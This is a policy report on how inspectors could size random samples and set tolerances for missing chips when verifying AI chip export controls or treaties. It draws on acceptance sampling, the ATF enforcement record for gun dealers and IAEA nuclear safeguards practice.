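Suppose that chips fail at Delta's rate, that one registry entry in 1,000 contains an error, and that 4 percent of the chips move to another site or owner each year. Only the failure rate comes from a measurement. If the operator updates the registry monthly, a move goes unrecorded for about 15 days on average, so m is 0.16 percent. Failed chips, with a 30-day delay, add 0.04 percent, and registry errors add 0.1 percent. The total, q, is about 0.3 percent, mostly because of unrecorded moves and registry errors.

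If the operator reports only twice a year, as BIS requires of some data centres, the average delay rises to three months for both moves and replacements. Moves then add 1 percent and failures 0.11 percent, raising q to about 1.2 percent even though the hardware is just as reliable. In a sample of 300 chips, the inspector should expect about one missing chip in the first case and between three and four in the second.

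Inspectors could measure q by checking fleets they have good reason to trust, but measuring a low rate takes a large sample. If they ask for 300 chips and see all of them, they can be 95 percent confident only that q is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 chips with none missing. The inspector general's samples of 173 and 175 weapons, designed for a margin of error of 3 percentage points at 90 percent confidence, were large enough to expose a 30 percent gap in the records but would be too small to measure rates this low. Operators who volunteer for such a trial would also probably keep better records than others, so the measured q would tend to be too low for the operators inspectors visit later.

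## What happens if a single missing chip counts as an alarm?

The strictest rule sets the tolerance at zero, so one missing chip raises an alarm. The parties don't have to negotiate how many missing chips to accept, and the rule needs the smallest sample for any given detection probability. The CNAS figure of 229 checks is based on this rule.

### How CNAS arrived at 229

In the CNAS example the stock, S, is one million chips, the number of diverted chips, N, is 10,000 and the required confidence, p, is 90 percent. A single random draw picks a diverted chip with probability N/S, here 1 percent, and misses with probability 99 percent. Two draws both miss with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − N/S)^n. Inspectors want this last figure to equal 1 − p, which is 10 percent. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

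n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

With these numbers, n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229.1. Repeating the sample every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds up to 500.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips diverted, so finding the same 10,000 chips takes more checks in a larger stock. Among ten million chips they make up only 0.1 percent, and the formula gives about 2,300 checks every six months. CNAS's rule of thumb of one check a year for every 2,000 chips comes from this calculation.

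The formula holds only under three conditions. Every chip must be equally likely to be diverted, although CNAS notes that inspectors could check trusted cloud providers less often. Every diverted chip in the sample must fail the check, with no replica passing in its place. Every chip that has not been diverted must pass. If this third condition held, a missing chip would prove diversion, so there would be no false alarms.

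### Adding honest absences

The last condition does not hold. The earlier estimates of the honest absence rate, q, ran from 0.04 percent to about 1.2 percent.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and has diverted none of them, and inspectors ask for 229. Each chip is there with probability 1 − q, so all of them are there with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

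1 − (1 − q)^n

In a sample of 229 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 9 percent if q is 0.04 percent, 68 percent if q is 0.5 percent, and 90 percent if q is 1 percent.

The last figure matches CNAS's 90 percent confidence because the two calculations are the same, with q in place of N/S. The rule depends only on whether any chip is missing, so an honest operator who cannot show 1 percent of its chips will set off an alarm as often as a diverter who has sold 1 percent and can show all the rest. A real diverter would also be unable to show some of its remaining chips for ordinary reasons. If q is 1 percent for both, the diverter would set off an alarm 99 percent of the time and the honest operator 90 percent.

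To keep false alarms below 5 percent with this sample, q would have to be under about 0.022 percent, or one chip in 4,500. Even the 0.04 percent estimate, which leaves out registry errors and unrecorded moves, is nearly twice that. Checking more chips makes false alarms more likely, because inspectors have more chances to pick a chip that is away for repair. If q is 0.5 percent, doubling the sample to about 460 raises the false-alarm probability from 68 to 90 percent.

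### How many alarms would be real?

How much inspectors should trust an alarm also depends on how common diversion is. Suppose they check 1,000 operators with large fleets, and 50 of them (5 percent) have each diverted 1 percent of their chips. The 5 percent is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true share of diverters. Suppose also that q is 0.5 percent for every operator.

Each diverter is then missing about 1.5 percent of its chips, and a sample of 229 raises an alarm at 48 of the 50. It also raises false alarms at 649 of the 950 honest operators, or 68 percent. Only 48 of the 697 alarms, or about 7 percent, are real. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, an alarm raises the chance that an operator is a diverter only from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

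A sample with no missing chips is much more informative than an alarm. About 303 operators pass, and only one or two of them are diverters, so passing cuts the chance of diversion from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. But at this absence rate, fewer than a third of honest operators pass.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of q, again with 229 chips per operator and 5 percent of operators diverting 1 percent of their chips.

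| Honest absence rate (q) | Alarm at an honest operator | Alarm at a diverter | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 9% | 91% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 92% | 19% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 95% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 97% | 7% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 5% |

Repeated checks multiply the false alarms. If inspectors visit all 1,000 operators four times a year and q is 0.5 percent, they will raise about 2,600 false alarms and 190 real ones. An honest operator would then have only a 1 percent chance of getting through the year without an alarm. Even at q = 0.04 percent, about three honest operators in ten would face at least one false alarm a year.

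If each alarm brought a penalty, the rule would also deter diversion less. At q = 0.5 percent, an honest operator already has a 68 percent chance of being penalised at each check, and diverting chips raises that to 97 percent. At q = 1 percent, diversion adds only nine percentage points to the risk. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), a monograph written partly for nuclear inspectors, Akira Okada observes that a false alarm often leaves both inspector and operator worse off, and that a model of deterrence has to include what each side stands to gain or lose.

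### One missing chip as the start of an inquiry

These numbers count against the one-chip rule only if an alarm has serious consequences, and the main proposals do not treat a missing chip as proof of cheating. Avellar and Grunewald write that their methods are meant to detect violations, not to enforce the rules on their own. They want investigators to follow up any reason for suspicion, so a missing chip would lead to an inquiry. Officials would then take enforcement action if the inquiry confirmed a violation.

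CNAS proposed spreading about 460 checks a year over the whole stock of one million chips, rather than drawing 229 chips from every operator, so most owners would rarely hear from the inspectors. At q = 0.5 percent, two or three of the 460 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and officials would have to ask their owners for a repair receipt or a shipping record. The CNAS budget covers about 33 staff, three in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad, who could easily handle this. At its planned capacity of 30,000 checks a year, the programme would open about 150 such inquiries a year, or five per office abroad.

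In the case that CNAS most feared, with 10,000 of the million chips smuggled, 460 checks would turn up four or five diverted chips along with the two or three chips missing for honest reasons. About two inquiries in three would then concern a diverted chip. This proportion is much higher than in the example of the 1,000 operators because one chip in 100 has been diverted, rather than one in 2,000. If diversion were as rare as in that example, about one inquiry in eleven would lead to a diverted chip, and officials would still have only two or three inquiries to deal with each year.

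Large-scale smuggling is plausible. In 2023 CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* cites a later CNAS estimate of more than 100,000 for 2024. If 10,000 of those chips had come from a registered stock of one million, that would have been 1% of the stock, the level of diversion the 229-chip sample is meant to catch.

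Zero tolerance can therefore work well as a rule for opening inquiries, provided that an inquiry places little burden on an honest owner. It does not work as a ground for accusation, because at any likely value of q officials would accuse many honest operators along with the diverters. If officials routinely answered a late chip with the temporary denial order that the CNAS plan permits, the two or three unlucky owners each year would face a sanction for a repair or a typing error.

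The number of inquiries the rule produces also depends on how many chips inspectors check. Grunewald describes a scheme in which importers would hire private auditors accredited by BIS. By this estimate, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent probability of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 each.

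An inspection in this scheme is a visit to a whole site, where auditors would check that the number of servers matches expectations and then examine a few closely. At 70 visits a month, they would make 420 in six months. They could not find one particular chip by drawing serial numbers, because a 95 percent chance of drawing it would require checking about 950,000 of the million chips. The estimate therefore seems to assume that a visit reveals whatever is missing from the site.

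Under the one-chip rule, a full count would raise an alarm at almost every site. At a site with 1,000 registered chips and q = 0.5 percent, the auditor should expect five missing chips, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99 percent. Counting servers instead would avoid many of these alarms, since a server with one chip out for repair still counts as present, but a diverter could then take chips and leave the servers. If auditors checked ten serial numbers at each site, about 5 percent of visits would find a chip missing for innocent reasons, or roughly 40 inquiries a year from 840 visits.

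### Zero tolerance for American gun dealers

A zero-tolerance rule for goods with serial numbers applied to American gun dealers from 2021 to 2025. Licensed dealers must record every gun they receive or sell, and inspectors from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) compare these records with the stock. In June 2021 the Biden administration told the agency to be stricter. Under ATF's *Enhanced Regulatory Enforcement Policy*, inspectors who found any of five wilful violations would start proceedings to revoke the dealer's licence unless there were extraordinary circumstances. The five were selling to a prohibited person, skipping a required background check, falsifying records, failing to answer a request to trace a gun, and refusing an inspection.

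ATF revoked five licences under the policy in the second half of 2021, 88 in 2022 and 157 in 2023. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that inspectors had recommended revocation in 0.53 percent of inspections between October 2010 and February 2022. In the 2024 fiscal year the figure was 2 percent, or 195 of the 9,696 inspections that ATF reported.

Most of the gun dealers who lost their licences probably deserved to. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reviewed the records of 91 revocations from 2021 and 2022 and found that most involved serious violations, such as taking part in gun trafficking or repeatedly selling to prohibited buyers. But in roughly a fifth of the cases, supervisors had overruled inspectors who recommended only a warning. A pawn shop in Colorado lost its licence for failing to run a background check. According to a former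 manager, the shop had run the check, but an employee had copied the wrong reference number onto the form.

A gun shop in Wyoming lost its licence after its first inspection because a document confirming a background check was missing. The owner told The Trace that the document was in the packet of records the inspectors returned, and that they had overlooked it. ATF would not reverse the decision, so the owner would have had to request a review or apply for a new licence. A chip inspector could make a similar mistake by misreading a rack map, and an automatic penalty would make it just as hard to correct.

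In principle the policy protected honest dealers, because ATF could revoke a licence only for a wilful violation. But William Weber, a former ATF investigator, told The Trace that the inspector on site no longer decided whether a violation was wilful, and that businesses could not explain themselves before the notice went out. Dealers could still contest the notice. By the end of 2023, 250 had lost their licences, 249 had kept them after a hearing, and another 173 had closed voluntarily. Smoking Gun, a gun-control campaign, points out in its defence of the policy, *Trump DOJ Ends Policy That Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*, that many dealers kept their licences by accepting a smaller penalty. The even split therefore does not mean that half of the notices were false alarms. Smoking Gun also calculates that the policy closed only about 0.14 percent of licensed businesses a year.

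ATF had already softened the policy in August 2024, so that a few inadvertent errors on forms might not count as wilful even if the dealer knew the rules. The Trace (2025) reported that the change became public only in January 2025, through a Texas gun shop owner's lawsuit against the policy. The Trump administration repealed the policy that April, after lobbying by the gun industry's trade association. When ATF (2025) announced a replacement in May, it said the old policy had penalised dealers for "simple mistakes" such as leaving a licence number off a form. The repeal followed a change of government, so it is weak evidence that the policy failed at catching bad dealers. But it shows that a few harsh penalties for paperwork errors can give a rule's opponents their best argument, even when most of the penalties are deserved.

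The most useful part of this history for chip inspections is how ATF treated guns that inspectors could not find. Missing guns were never among the five violations, and ATF's figures suggest this was because follow-up resolved most cases. In the 2012 fiscal year, inspectors made more than 13,100 inspections and initially found 85,600 guns that dealers could neither locate nor show they had sold, according to ATF's *FFL Compliance Inspections* (2013). Working through the records with the dealers cut this to about 11,900, a reduction of 86 percent. In 2007 the number fell 76 percent, from nearly 130,000 to about 31,000, according to ATF's *FFL Compliance Inspections* (2008). In 2012 ATF revoked or declined to renew only about 97 licences.

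These percentages may not apply to chips, because shops sell guns every day while chips mostly stay in their racks. And even a gun with a matching sales record may have gone to a trafficker. But if follow-up resolved honest chip absences at the 2012 rate, the 460 annual checks would leave about one unexplained case every three years.

ATF still takes a graduated approach to missing guns. Under its *Federal Firearms Administrative Action Policy and Procedures* (2025), inspectors first reconcile a dealer's stock with the records. Guns that are still missing generally lead to a warning conference, a formal meeting about the dealer's future compliance, unless they reflect "isolated mistakes". Revoking the dealer's licence is usually recommended only when the violations are wilful and also extensive or systemic. The order sets no number of missing guns at which isolated mistakes become extensive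 violations.

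## How do inspectors choose how many missing chips to tolerate?

Factories face a similar problem when they buy parts. A buyer who cannot test every part in a delivery tests a random sample. Most deliveries contain a few bad parts, so the buyer needs a rule for how many to accept. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on such rules, describes how buyer and supplier agree on a sample size and an acceptance number, the largest number of bad parts in the sample that still lets the delivery through. In chip inspections, missing chips take the place of bad parts, and the acceptance number is the tolerance, c.

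### Four choices and two conditions

Inspectors have to settle four numbers before they can calculate a tolerance:

- the honest absence rate, q
- the quantity of concern, N, as a share of the operator's stock, S
- the highest false-alarm probability they will accept, α (alpha)
- the lowest detection probability they will accept, 1 − β, where β (beta) is the chance of missing the diversion

They then solve for the sample size, n, and the tolerance, c.

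An honest operator is missing a share q of its chips, and a diverter roughly q + N/S. If each chip in the sample is missing with probability p, the binomial distribution gives the probability that exactly k of the n chips are missing:

P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to pick k chips out of n. The sum P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c) is the probability that the sample raises no alarm. This sum must be at least 1 − α when p = q, so that honest operators usually pass. It must be at most β when p = q + N/S, so that diverters usually fail.

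Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, q is 0.5 percent and the quantity of concern is 1,000 chips, or 1 percent of the stock. An operator who diverted that many would then be missing 1.5 percent of its chips. Suppose inspectors want at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion. According to the textbook, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of a missed detection are customary in industry.

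For each tolerance, the first condition sets a maximum sample size and the second sets a minimum. With a tolerance of zero, inspectors need at least 153 chips to detect the diverter with 90 percent probability, but they can take at most 10 without the false alarm rate exceeding 5 percent. Raising the tolerance raises both limits, and the maximum eventually overtakes the minimum. At a tolerance of six, inspectors need at least 700 chips and can take at most 658. At seven, they need at least 783 and can take up to 797. Seven is therefore the smallest tolerance that works. A convenient sample size within the range is 790 chips, with an alarm if eight or more are missing.

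In a sample of 790 chips, the honest operator is missing about four on average and has a 4.8 percent chance of a false alarm. The diverter is missing about 12 on average and triggers an alarm 90.5 percent of the time. The binomial formula assumes that the stock is much larger than the sample. For a small operator, inspectors would use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for never drawing the same chip twice, and could usually take a somewhat smaller sample.

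### What the extra chips buy

The larger design lowers the chance of detection by about six percentage points compared with the rule of 229 chips and no tolerance, but it removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 operators, including 50 diverters, it would raise about 45 false alarms and 45 real ones. About half of the alarms would be real, compared with 7 percent under the no-tolerance rule.

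Raising the tolerance without enlarging the sample would not achieve this. With 229 chips, inspectors would need a tolerance of three to keep false alarms below 5 percent, and would then detect the diverter only 45 percent of the time. In a sample that small, the honest operator is missing about one chip on average and the diverter between three and four, so luck can easily make one look like the other. The extra 560 chips make the two easier to distinguish because the gap between their averages grows in proportion to the sample, while the random variation around each average grows only with the square root of the sample.

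Samples of 790 also use many checks. The programme that CNAS proposed could make 30,000 checks a year at its planned capacity, enough for only about 38 such samples. This design therefore suits a few very large operators, or a single verdict on one country's whole stock. If 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of one million, the shares would be the same as in the example, so two samples a year would take 1,580 checks instead of the 460 that CNAS calculated.

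The table gives the smallest design for other absence rates. In each case the diverter has taken 1 percent of its chips, the detection probability is 90 percent and false alarms stay below 5 percent.

| Honest absence rate (q) | Smallest sample (n) | Tolerance (c) | Average missing, honest operator | Average missing, diverter | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 373 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.0% |
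| 0.1% | 353 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9% |
| 0.3% | 613 | 4 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 783 | 7 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 4.6% |
| 0.8% | 1,051 | 13 | 8.4 | 18.9 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 1,235 | 18 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 4.6% |

The first two rows need almost the same sample because a tolerance has to be a whole number, and zero is too strict even for an absence rate of 0.04 percent. In the rows below them, the sample grows quickly. By the earlier estimates, q is about 0.3 percent for an operator that updates its registry monthly and 1.2 percent for one that reports twice a year. Inspectors would need a sample more than twice as large for the second operator, so prompt reporting saves them a lot of work.

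The quantity of concern matters even more. In the main example, inspectors would need to check only 266 chips, with a tolerance of three, to detect a diversion of 2 percent, but nearly 2,500 to detect one of 0.5 percent. The quantity of concern also matters in nuclear inspections. *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) modelled inspections of uranium fuel plants and varied seven inputs, including the false-alarm probability. The amount of uranium that inspectors aimed to detect was among the strongest influences on both the cost of inspection and the chance of catching a diversion.

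### When chips go missing together

The binomial formula also assumes that chips go missing independently of one another. Removing whole servers breaks that assumption. The average number of missing chips in an honest sample stays the same, but the count varies more from sample to sample.

Statisticians describe the link with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if chips in the same group go missing independently and 1 if they always go missing together. If the sample contains m chips from each group, the variance of the honest count is larger by a factor of

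1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose that inspectors save time by picking 99 servers at random and checking all eight chips in each, or 792 chips in total. If chips leave only as whole servers, ρ is 1 and the variance is 8 times what the binomial formula gives, so the standard deviation rises from about 2 chips to 5.6. Under a tolerance of seven, a single missing server raises an alarm. With q at 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of the 99 servers is away is 39 percent, about eight times the false-alarm probability from the binomial formula. If half of the absences came from whole servers and half from single chips, ρ would be about 0.5, the variance factor 4.5 and the false-alarm probability 22 percent.

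Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by drawing individual serial numbers. If they draw 790 chips from 100,000, few of the 790 will share a server, so the average value of m is about 1.06. The spread then grows by less than 3 percent even if ρ is 1. But at a site with only 1,000 chips, a sample of 790 would include most of the chips in a typical server, and the problem would return.

Large shipments make false alarms more likely even when inspectors draw serial numbers one by one. Suppose that 800 of the 100,000 chips are in a customs warehouse on the day of the check. The sample will include about six of them, plus about four chips that are missing for other reasons, which raises the chance of a false alarm to about 80 percent. If the operator reports the shipment before the draw, inspectors can set those serial numbers aside and check them separately.

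When simple formulas don't fit, inspectors can run simulations instead. The 2021 conference paper *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a computer model of nuclear inspections that estimates detection probabilities under realistic conditions. The model's developers used it to test standard assumptions, including the assumption that a diverter takes an equal amount from every container. The paper does not cover items that go missing in groups, but the same approach would work for them. Inspectors could enter an operator's rack map and repair history, simulate thousands of draws and count how often an honest site would fail.

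### When the estimate of q is wrong

With a sample of 790 chips and a tolerance of seven, the false-alarm probability rises from 4.8 to 30 percent if the true absence rate is 0.8 percent instead of 0.5 percent, because an honest operator will then be missing more than six of the sampled chips on average.

An error of that size is quite likely. Suppose that inspectors ask for 3,000 chips in a trial at honest sites and find 15 missing, or 0.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.28 to 0.82 percent. Regular inspections would narrow the range. After 20 samples of 790 chips each, with 79 missing in total, it would be about 0.4 to 0.6 percent, although any undetected diverters among the 20 operators would push the estimate up.

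Inspectors could assume a high rate to be safe, but they would then miss more diversions. If they planned for 0.8 percent, they would draw 1,051 chips and tolerate 13 missing. If q were actually 0.5 percent, this design would detect a 1 percent diversion only 71 percent of the time. Similarly, if q is actually 0.2 percent, the original design, which samples 790 chips and tolerates seven, detects a 1 percent diversion 73 percent of the time.

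### Who should set the error rates

The right balance depends on the harm that each error does, so *Attribute Sampling Plans* recommends a lower β where bad parts are costly and a lower α where wrongly rejecting a good delivery is costly. The same reasoning can be made exact. If inspectors want to keep the expected cost of their mistakes as low as possible, they should raise an alarm at k missing chips when

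[P(k) for a diverter / P(k) for an honest operator] × [diverters / honest operators] × [cost of a missed diversion / cost of a false alarm] > 1

In the 790-chip design, the first ratio is 0.8 at seven missing chips, 2.4 at eight and 7.4 at nine, so it roughly triples with each additional missing chip. If 5 percent of operators divert chips, a tolerance of seven is best when a missed diversion is about 8 to 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The best tolerance is six if a missed diversion is 25 to 70 times as bad, and eight if it is three to seven times as bad. Officials therefore don't need a precise estimate of this multiple, since a threefold change moves the best tolerance by only one chip.

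Both errors do more harm under a treaty than in export enforcement, because a false alarm could damage the agreement and a missed diversion could let a state build a large secret cluster. The parties to a treaty therefore have good reason to use larger samples. By checking about 1,460 chips and tolerating up to 14 missing, they could cut false alarms to 1 percent and raise detection to 95 percent.

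The inspectors should probably not choose the error rates alone. An export agency gets the blame for smuggled chips, while companies bear most of the harm from false alarms, so an agency left to itself would tend to set the tolerance too low. A public rule that companies could comment on would partly correct this. Under a treaty, each state is inspected and also relies on inspections of the others, so it has a reason to care about both false alarms and missed violations. The parties would need to agree on the numbers before the first check, because afterwards each side would favour the threshold that gave the verdict it wanted.

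Nuclear specialists had split the decision in a similar way by 1975. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) treats the overall false-alarm probability as a value agreed by the parties. Within that limit, the inspector sets the thresholds that give the best chance of detecting a diverter who uses the best strategy for avoiding detection.

Any agreement must also state the period that the false-alarm probability covers. A 4.8 percent chance of a false alarm at each visit becomes about an 18 percent chance of at least one over a year with four visits. To keep the yearly figure below 5 percent with samples of 790 chips, inspectors would have to raise the tolerance to nine missing chips per sample. A single visit would then detect a diversion of 1 percent of the chips about 75 percent of the time, and two visits would detect it 94 percent of the time if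 the diverted chips were still missing at the second visit.

### What nuclear inspectors chose

In a booklet with data up to 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm probability below 5 percent, close to the rates in the chip example. According to Mullen and Reardon, expert working groups had suggested 90 to 99 percent for detection and 1 to 10 percent for false alarms. The agency has since moved towards fewer false alarms. Its current *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm probability and lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common targets for detection.

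Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid use a different kind of threshold. Inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. Some difference always remains, because no measurement is exact. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that the system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds two to three times its standard deviation, written σ (sigma).

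For a sample of 790 chips, the honest average is 3.95 missing chips and σ is 1.98. Two sigma above the average is 7.9 and three sigma is 9.9, so this rule sets the alarm thresholds at eight and ten. The rule assumes a normal distribution, which would put the false-alarm probabilities at about 2.3 and 0.1 percent, but the binomial distribution gives 4.8 and 0.7 percent. A small count cannot fall below zero but can rise well above its average, so high results are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Inspectors who count chips should therefore calculate the threshold directly from the binomial distribution.

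For separate items such as fuel assemblies, the nuclear approach is much closer to the one-chip rule. The glossary's formula for the number of items to check includes no tolerance. For 1,000 missing items in a stock of 100,000 and a 90 percent detection probability, the formula gives a sample of 230, one more than the CNAS figure. If inspectors find a defective item, they may draw a follow-up sample.

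The nuclear error rates are weaker precedents than they look. An advisory group of technical experts proposed them in 1977, and Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that both the group and the IAEA treated them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging their effectiveness, not as requirements. According to the IAEA booklet, the rates were based on policy as well as technical factors.

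According to a footnote in the booklet, the agency used the 5 percent figure only to calculate sample sizes. The real probability of a false alarm was far lower, because inspectors followed up every anomaly to rule out innocent causes. In 1982 the agency made almost 1,700 inspections. It found numerous anomalies each year, mostly from printing errors, misunderstandings, measurement errors and faulty instruments, and it resolved all of them. Mullen and Reardon likewise treated the false-alarm probability as the chance of starting an investigation at a given plant in a given year. A chip treaty that copied the 5 percent figure but attached a harsher response to an alarm would be much stricter than the nuclear system.

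The IAEA sometimes also raised the amount of missing material its inspections were meant to detect. Its usual standard is one significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one nuclear explosive. At plants that process material in bulk, measurement errors were about 1 percent of the total, which at a large plant could exceed one significant quantity. In a few cases the agency therefore planned its inspections to detect up to five significant quantities instead of one. Chip inspectors facing a high absence rate could likewise aim to detect only larger diversions. Such concessions are open to dispute. Cochran recalls that his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had argued that the agency's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were already about eight times too large.

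### Warning limits and action limits

With a single threshold of eight missing chips, seven is a pass and eight raises an alarm, although the evidence is almost the same. A two-level scheme sets a lower warning limit and a higher action limit. Results below the warning limit pass, those at or above the action limit raise an alarm, and those in between lead to more checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar approach without numerical limits, in which cheap location checks over the network would come first and inspectors would follow up anomalies by video or in person.

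Manufacturers draw a second sample when the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a delivery of 1,000 parts. In the first, the buyer tests 134 parts and accepts the delivery if at most three are bad. In the second, the buyer tests 88 parts, accepts the delivery if at most one is bad and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are bad, the buyer tests another 88 and accepts the delivery if the two samples contain at most four bad parts in total. The second plan catches poor deliveries equally well, rejects slightly fewer good ones and needs fewer tests on average.

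For the main chip example, inspectors could draw 790 chips, with a warning limit of 6 missing chips and an action limit of 11. With 6 to 10 missing, they would draw another 790 and raise an alarm if the two samples together were missing 16 or more. About 79 percent of honest operators would pass on the first sample, and about 20 percent would face a second. The overall false-alarm probability would be 0.8 percent and the detection probability 95 percent. An honest operator would have to show about 950 chips on average, compared with about 1,460 for a single sample that performed as well.

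For an operator with better records, inspectors could use a published table. The University of York's *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* lists plans with the customary 5 and 10 percent risks and a second sample twice as large as the first. For q = 0.1 percent and a diversion of 1 percent, one of its plans gives a first sample of 221 chips. Inspectors pass the operator if none is missing and raise an alarm if three or more are. If one or two are missing, they check another 442 chips and raise an alarm if the total missing from both samples reaches three. An honest operator would have to show about 310 chips on average, compared with 353 in the single-sample design.

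A second sample corrects for bad luck in the first, but not for a wrong estimate of q. If q is actually 0.8 percent, the false-alarm probability of the 790-chip scheme rises from 0.8 to 20 percent, which is lower than the single sample's 30 percent but still far too high. Repeated warnings at operators with no other signs of diversion would suggest that the estimate needs correcting.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a suspicious result to repeat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current a GPU draws, to detect hidden training on a chip that is supposed to be running a finished model. The monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive stretches of time look suspicious. In one day of tests it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with no false alarms while the chip was generating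 text and at most four while it was idle. The wait is short because the monitor takes measurements in quick succession, but chip inspectors who waited for three bad visits out of five could give a diverter a year or more before raising an alarm.

Delay is also the main weakness of a second sample. According to the textbook, two-sample plans work badly when tests are slow or take place elsewhere. If inspectors announced a second list a week after the first, a diverter could use the time to borrow chips or prepare paperwork. For an on-site check, inspectors could draw both lists beforehand, keep the second sealed, and open it during the same visit if the first result reached the warning limit. Where owners have to ship chips to an embassy, a second list would add at least 24 to 48 hours.

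## How can an explanation for a missing chip be checked?

The tolerances in the previous section cover every missing chip, whatever the operator says about it. Inspectors could instead count only unexplained absences, meaning missing chips for which no evidence has confirmed an explanation in the time allowed. If they count every missing chip, a forged receipt cannot change the result and nobody has to argue about paperwork before the verdict. But a chip on a repair bench then counts as much as one that has vanished, and inspectors need a larger sample to compensate.

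The operator in the main example has 100,000 chips, of which 500 are missing for innocent reasons. If evidence confirms the explanations for nine in ten of those, 50 chips remain unexplained, and the rate of unexplained missing chips falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. To detect a diversion of 1 percent with 90 percent probability, inspectors then need to check only 370 chips with a tolerance of one, instead of 783 with a tolerance of seven. The false alarm rate falls from 4.6 to 1.5 percent. Checking the explanations adds little paperwork, because a sample of 370 from this operator would include about two missing chips.

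Explanations also help with chips that go missing together. One work order can account for all eight chips in a server, and one waybill can account for 800 chips in a customs warehouse.

### Why the explanation has to come before the draw

These savings disappear if a diverter can explain its diverted chips too. Suppose an operator has sold 1,000 chips to a forbidden buyer. A sample of 370 will include about four of them. If inspectors announce the serial numbers before asking for explanations, the operator has to invent stories and prepare papers for only those four or so chips.

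Inspectors should therefore accept an explanation only if it was in the registry before they drew the sample. The diverter then has to guess which chips to cover. It would have to file about 600 false entries to cut the chance of an alarm from 90 to 50 percent, even if inspectors believed every one. That would more than double the number of chips the operator lists as absent.

An entry must be in the registry before the draw, though the evidence for it can arrive later. The registry's staff, not the operator, should record the time of each entry. If inspectors give notice of a visit, the cut-off should be the moment of the notice, because a diverter could otherwise add entries between the notice and the draw. Inspectors could save a copy of the registry before they ask for the inventory and shipping logs that Avellar and Grunewald want operators to submit ahead of a visit.

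The rule will catch some honest operators. A technician may pull a chip on Monday and log it on Friday, after a draw on Wednesday. The late explanation can still close the inquiry into that chip, but the chip stays in the count, and the tolerance is meant to absorb such cases. The rule works only if operators report quickly. In the earlier illustration, 0.45 percent of chips failed and 4 percent moved each year. If operators recorded these changes four days late on average, about 0.05 percent of chips would be absent without a log entry on any given day, compared with about 1.1 percent if they reported twice a year.

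Typing errors need an exception, because an operator cannot report a mistake it hasn't noticed. Inspectors could accept a correction after the draw if the operator shows them a chip whose number is nearly identical to the missing chip's registered number, no other registry entry has the number on the chip shown, and the maker confirms that it never issued the registered number. Without the maker's confirmation, an operator could sell a registered chip, show inspectors an unregistered one with a similar number, and claim that the registry entry contained a typing error.

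### What a status entry should contain

A registry that lists only an owner and an address cannot record why a chip is missing. It also needs a status for each chip, and any status other than "in use" needs a date, a location and an expiry. The periods in the table are illustrative.

| Status | Location to record | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| In repair on site | Building and workshop | After 30 days |
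| In repair elsewhere | Repairer's address and return case number | After 30 days, unless the repairer confirms that it still has the chip |
| Replaced | Where the old chip went, and the new chip's serial number | After 30 days, unless the maker confirms that the old chip arrived |
| In transit | Sender, destination and carrier | 14 days after the planned arrival |
| Spare, or failed and kept | Building, room and shelf | After six months, renewable |
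| Destroyed | Place, and the firm that did the work | After 30 days, unless inspectors accept the evidence |
| Sold | Buyer and new address | After 14 days, unless the buyer registers the chip |

An explanation lapses when its entry expires. If inspectors then draw the chip and the operator cannot show it, they count it as an unexplained absence.

### How nuclear plants record the same events

Nuclear inspectors already work with records of this kind. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares them to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences". A plant records each change in its stock of uranium or plutonium in its accounts, under a code for the type of change. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines the common types, mostly by quoting the agency's 1972 model for agreements with states.

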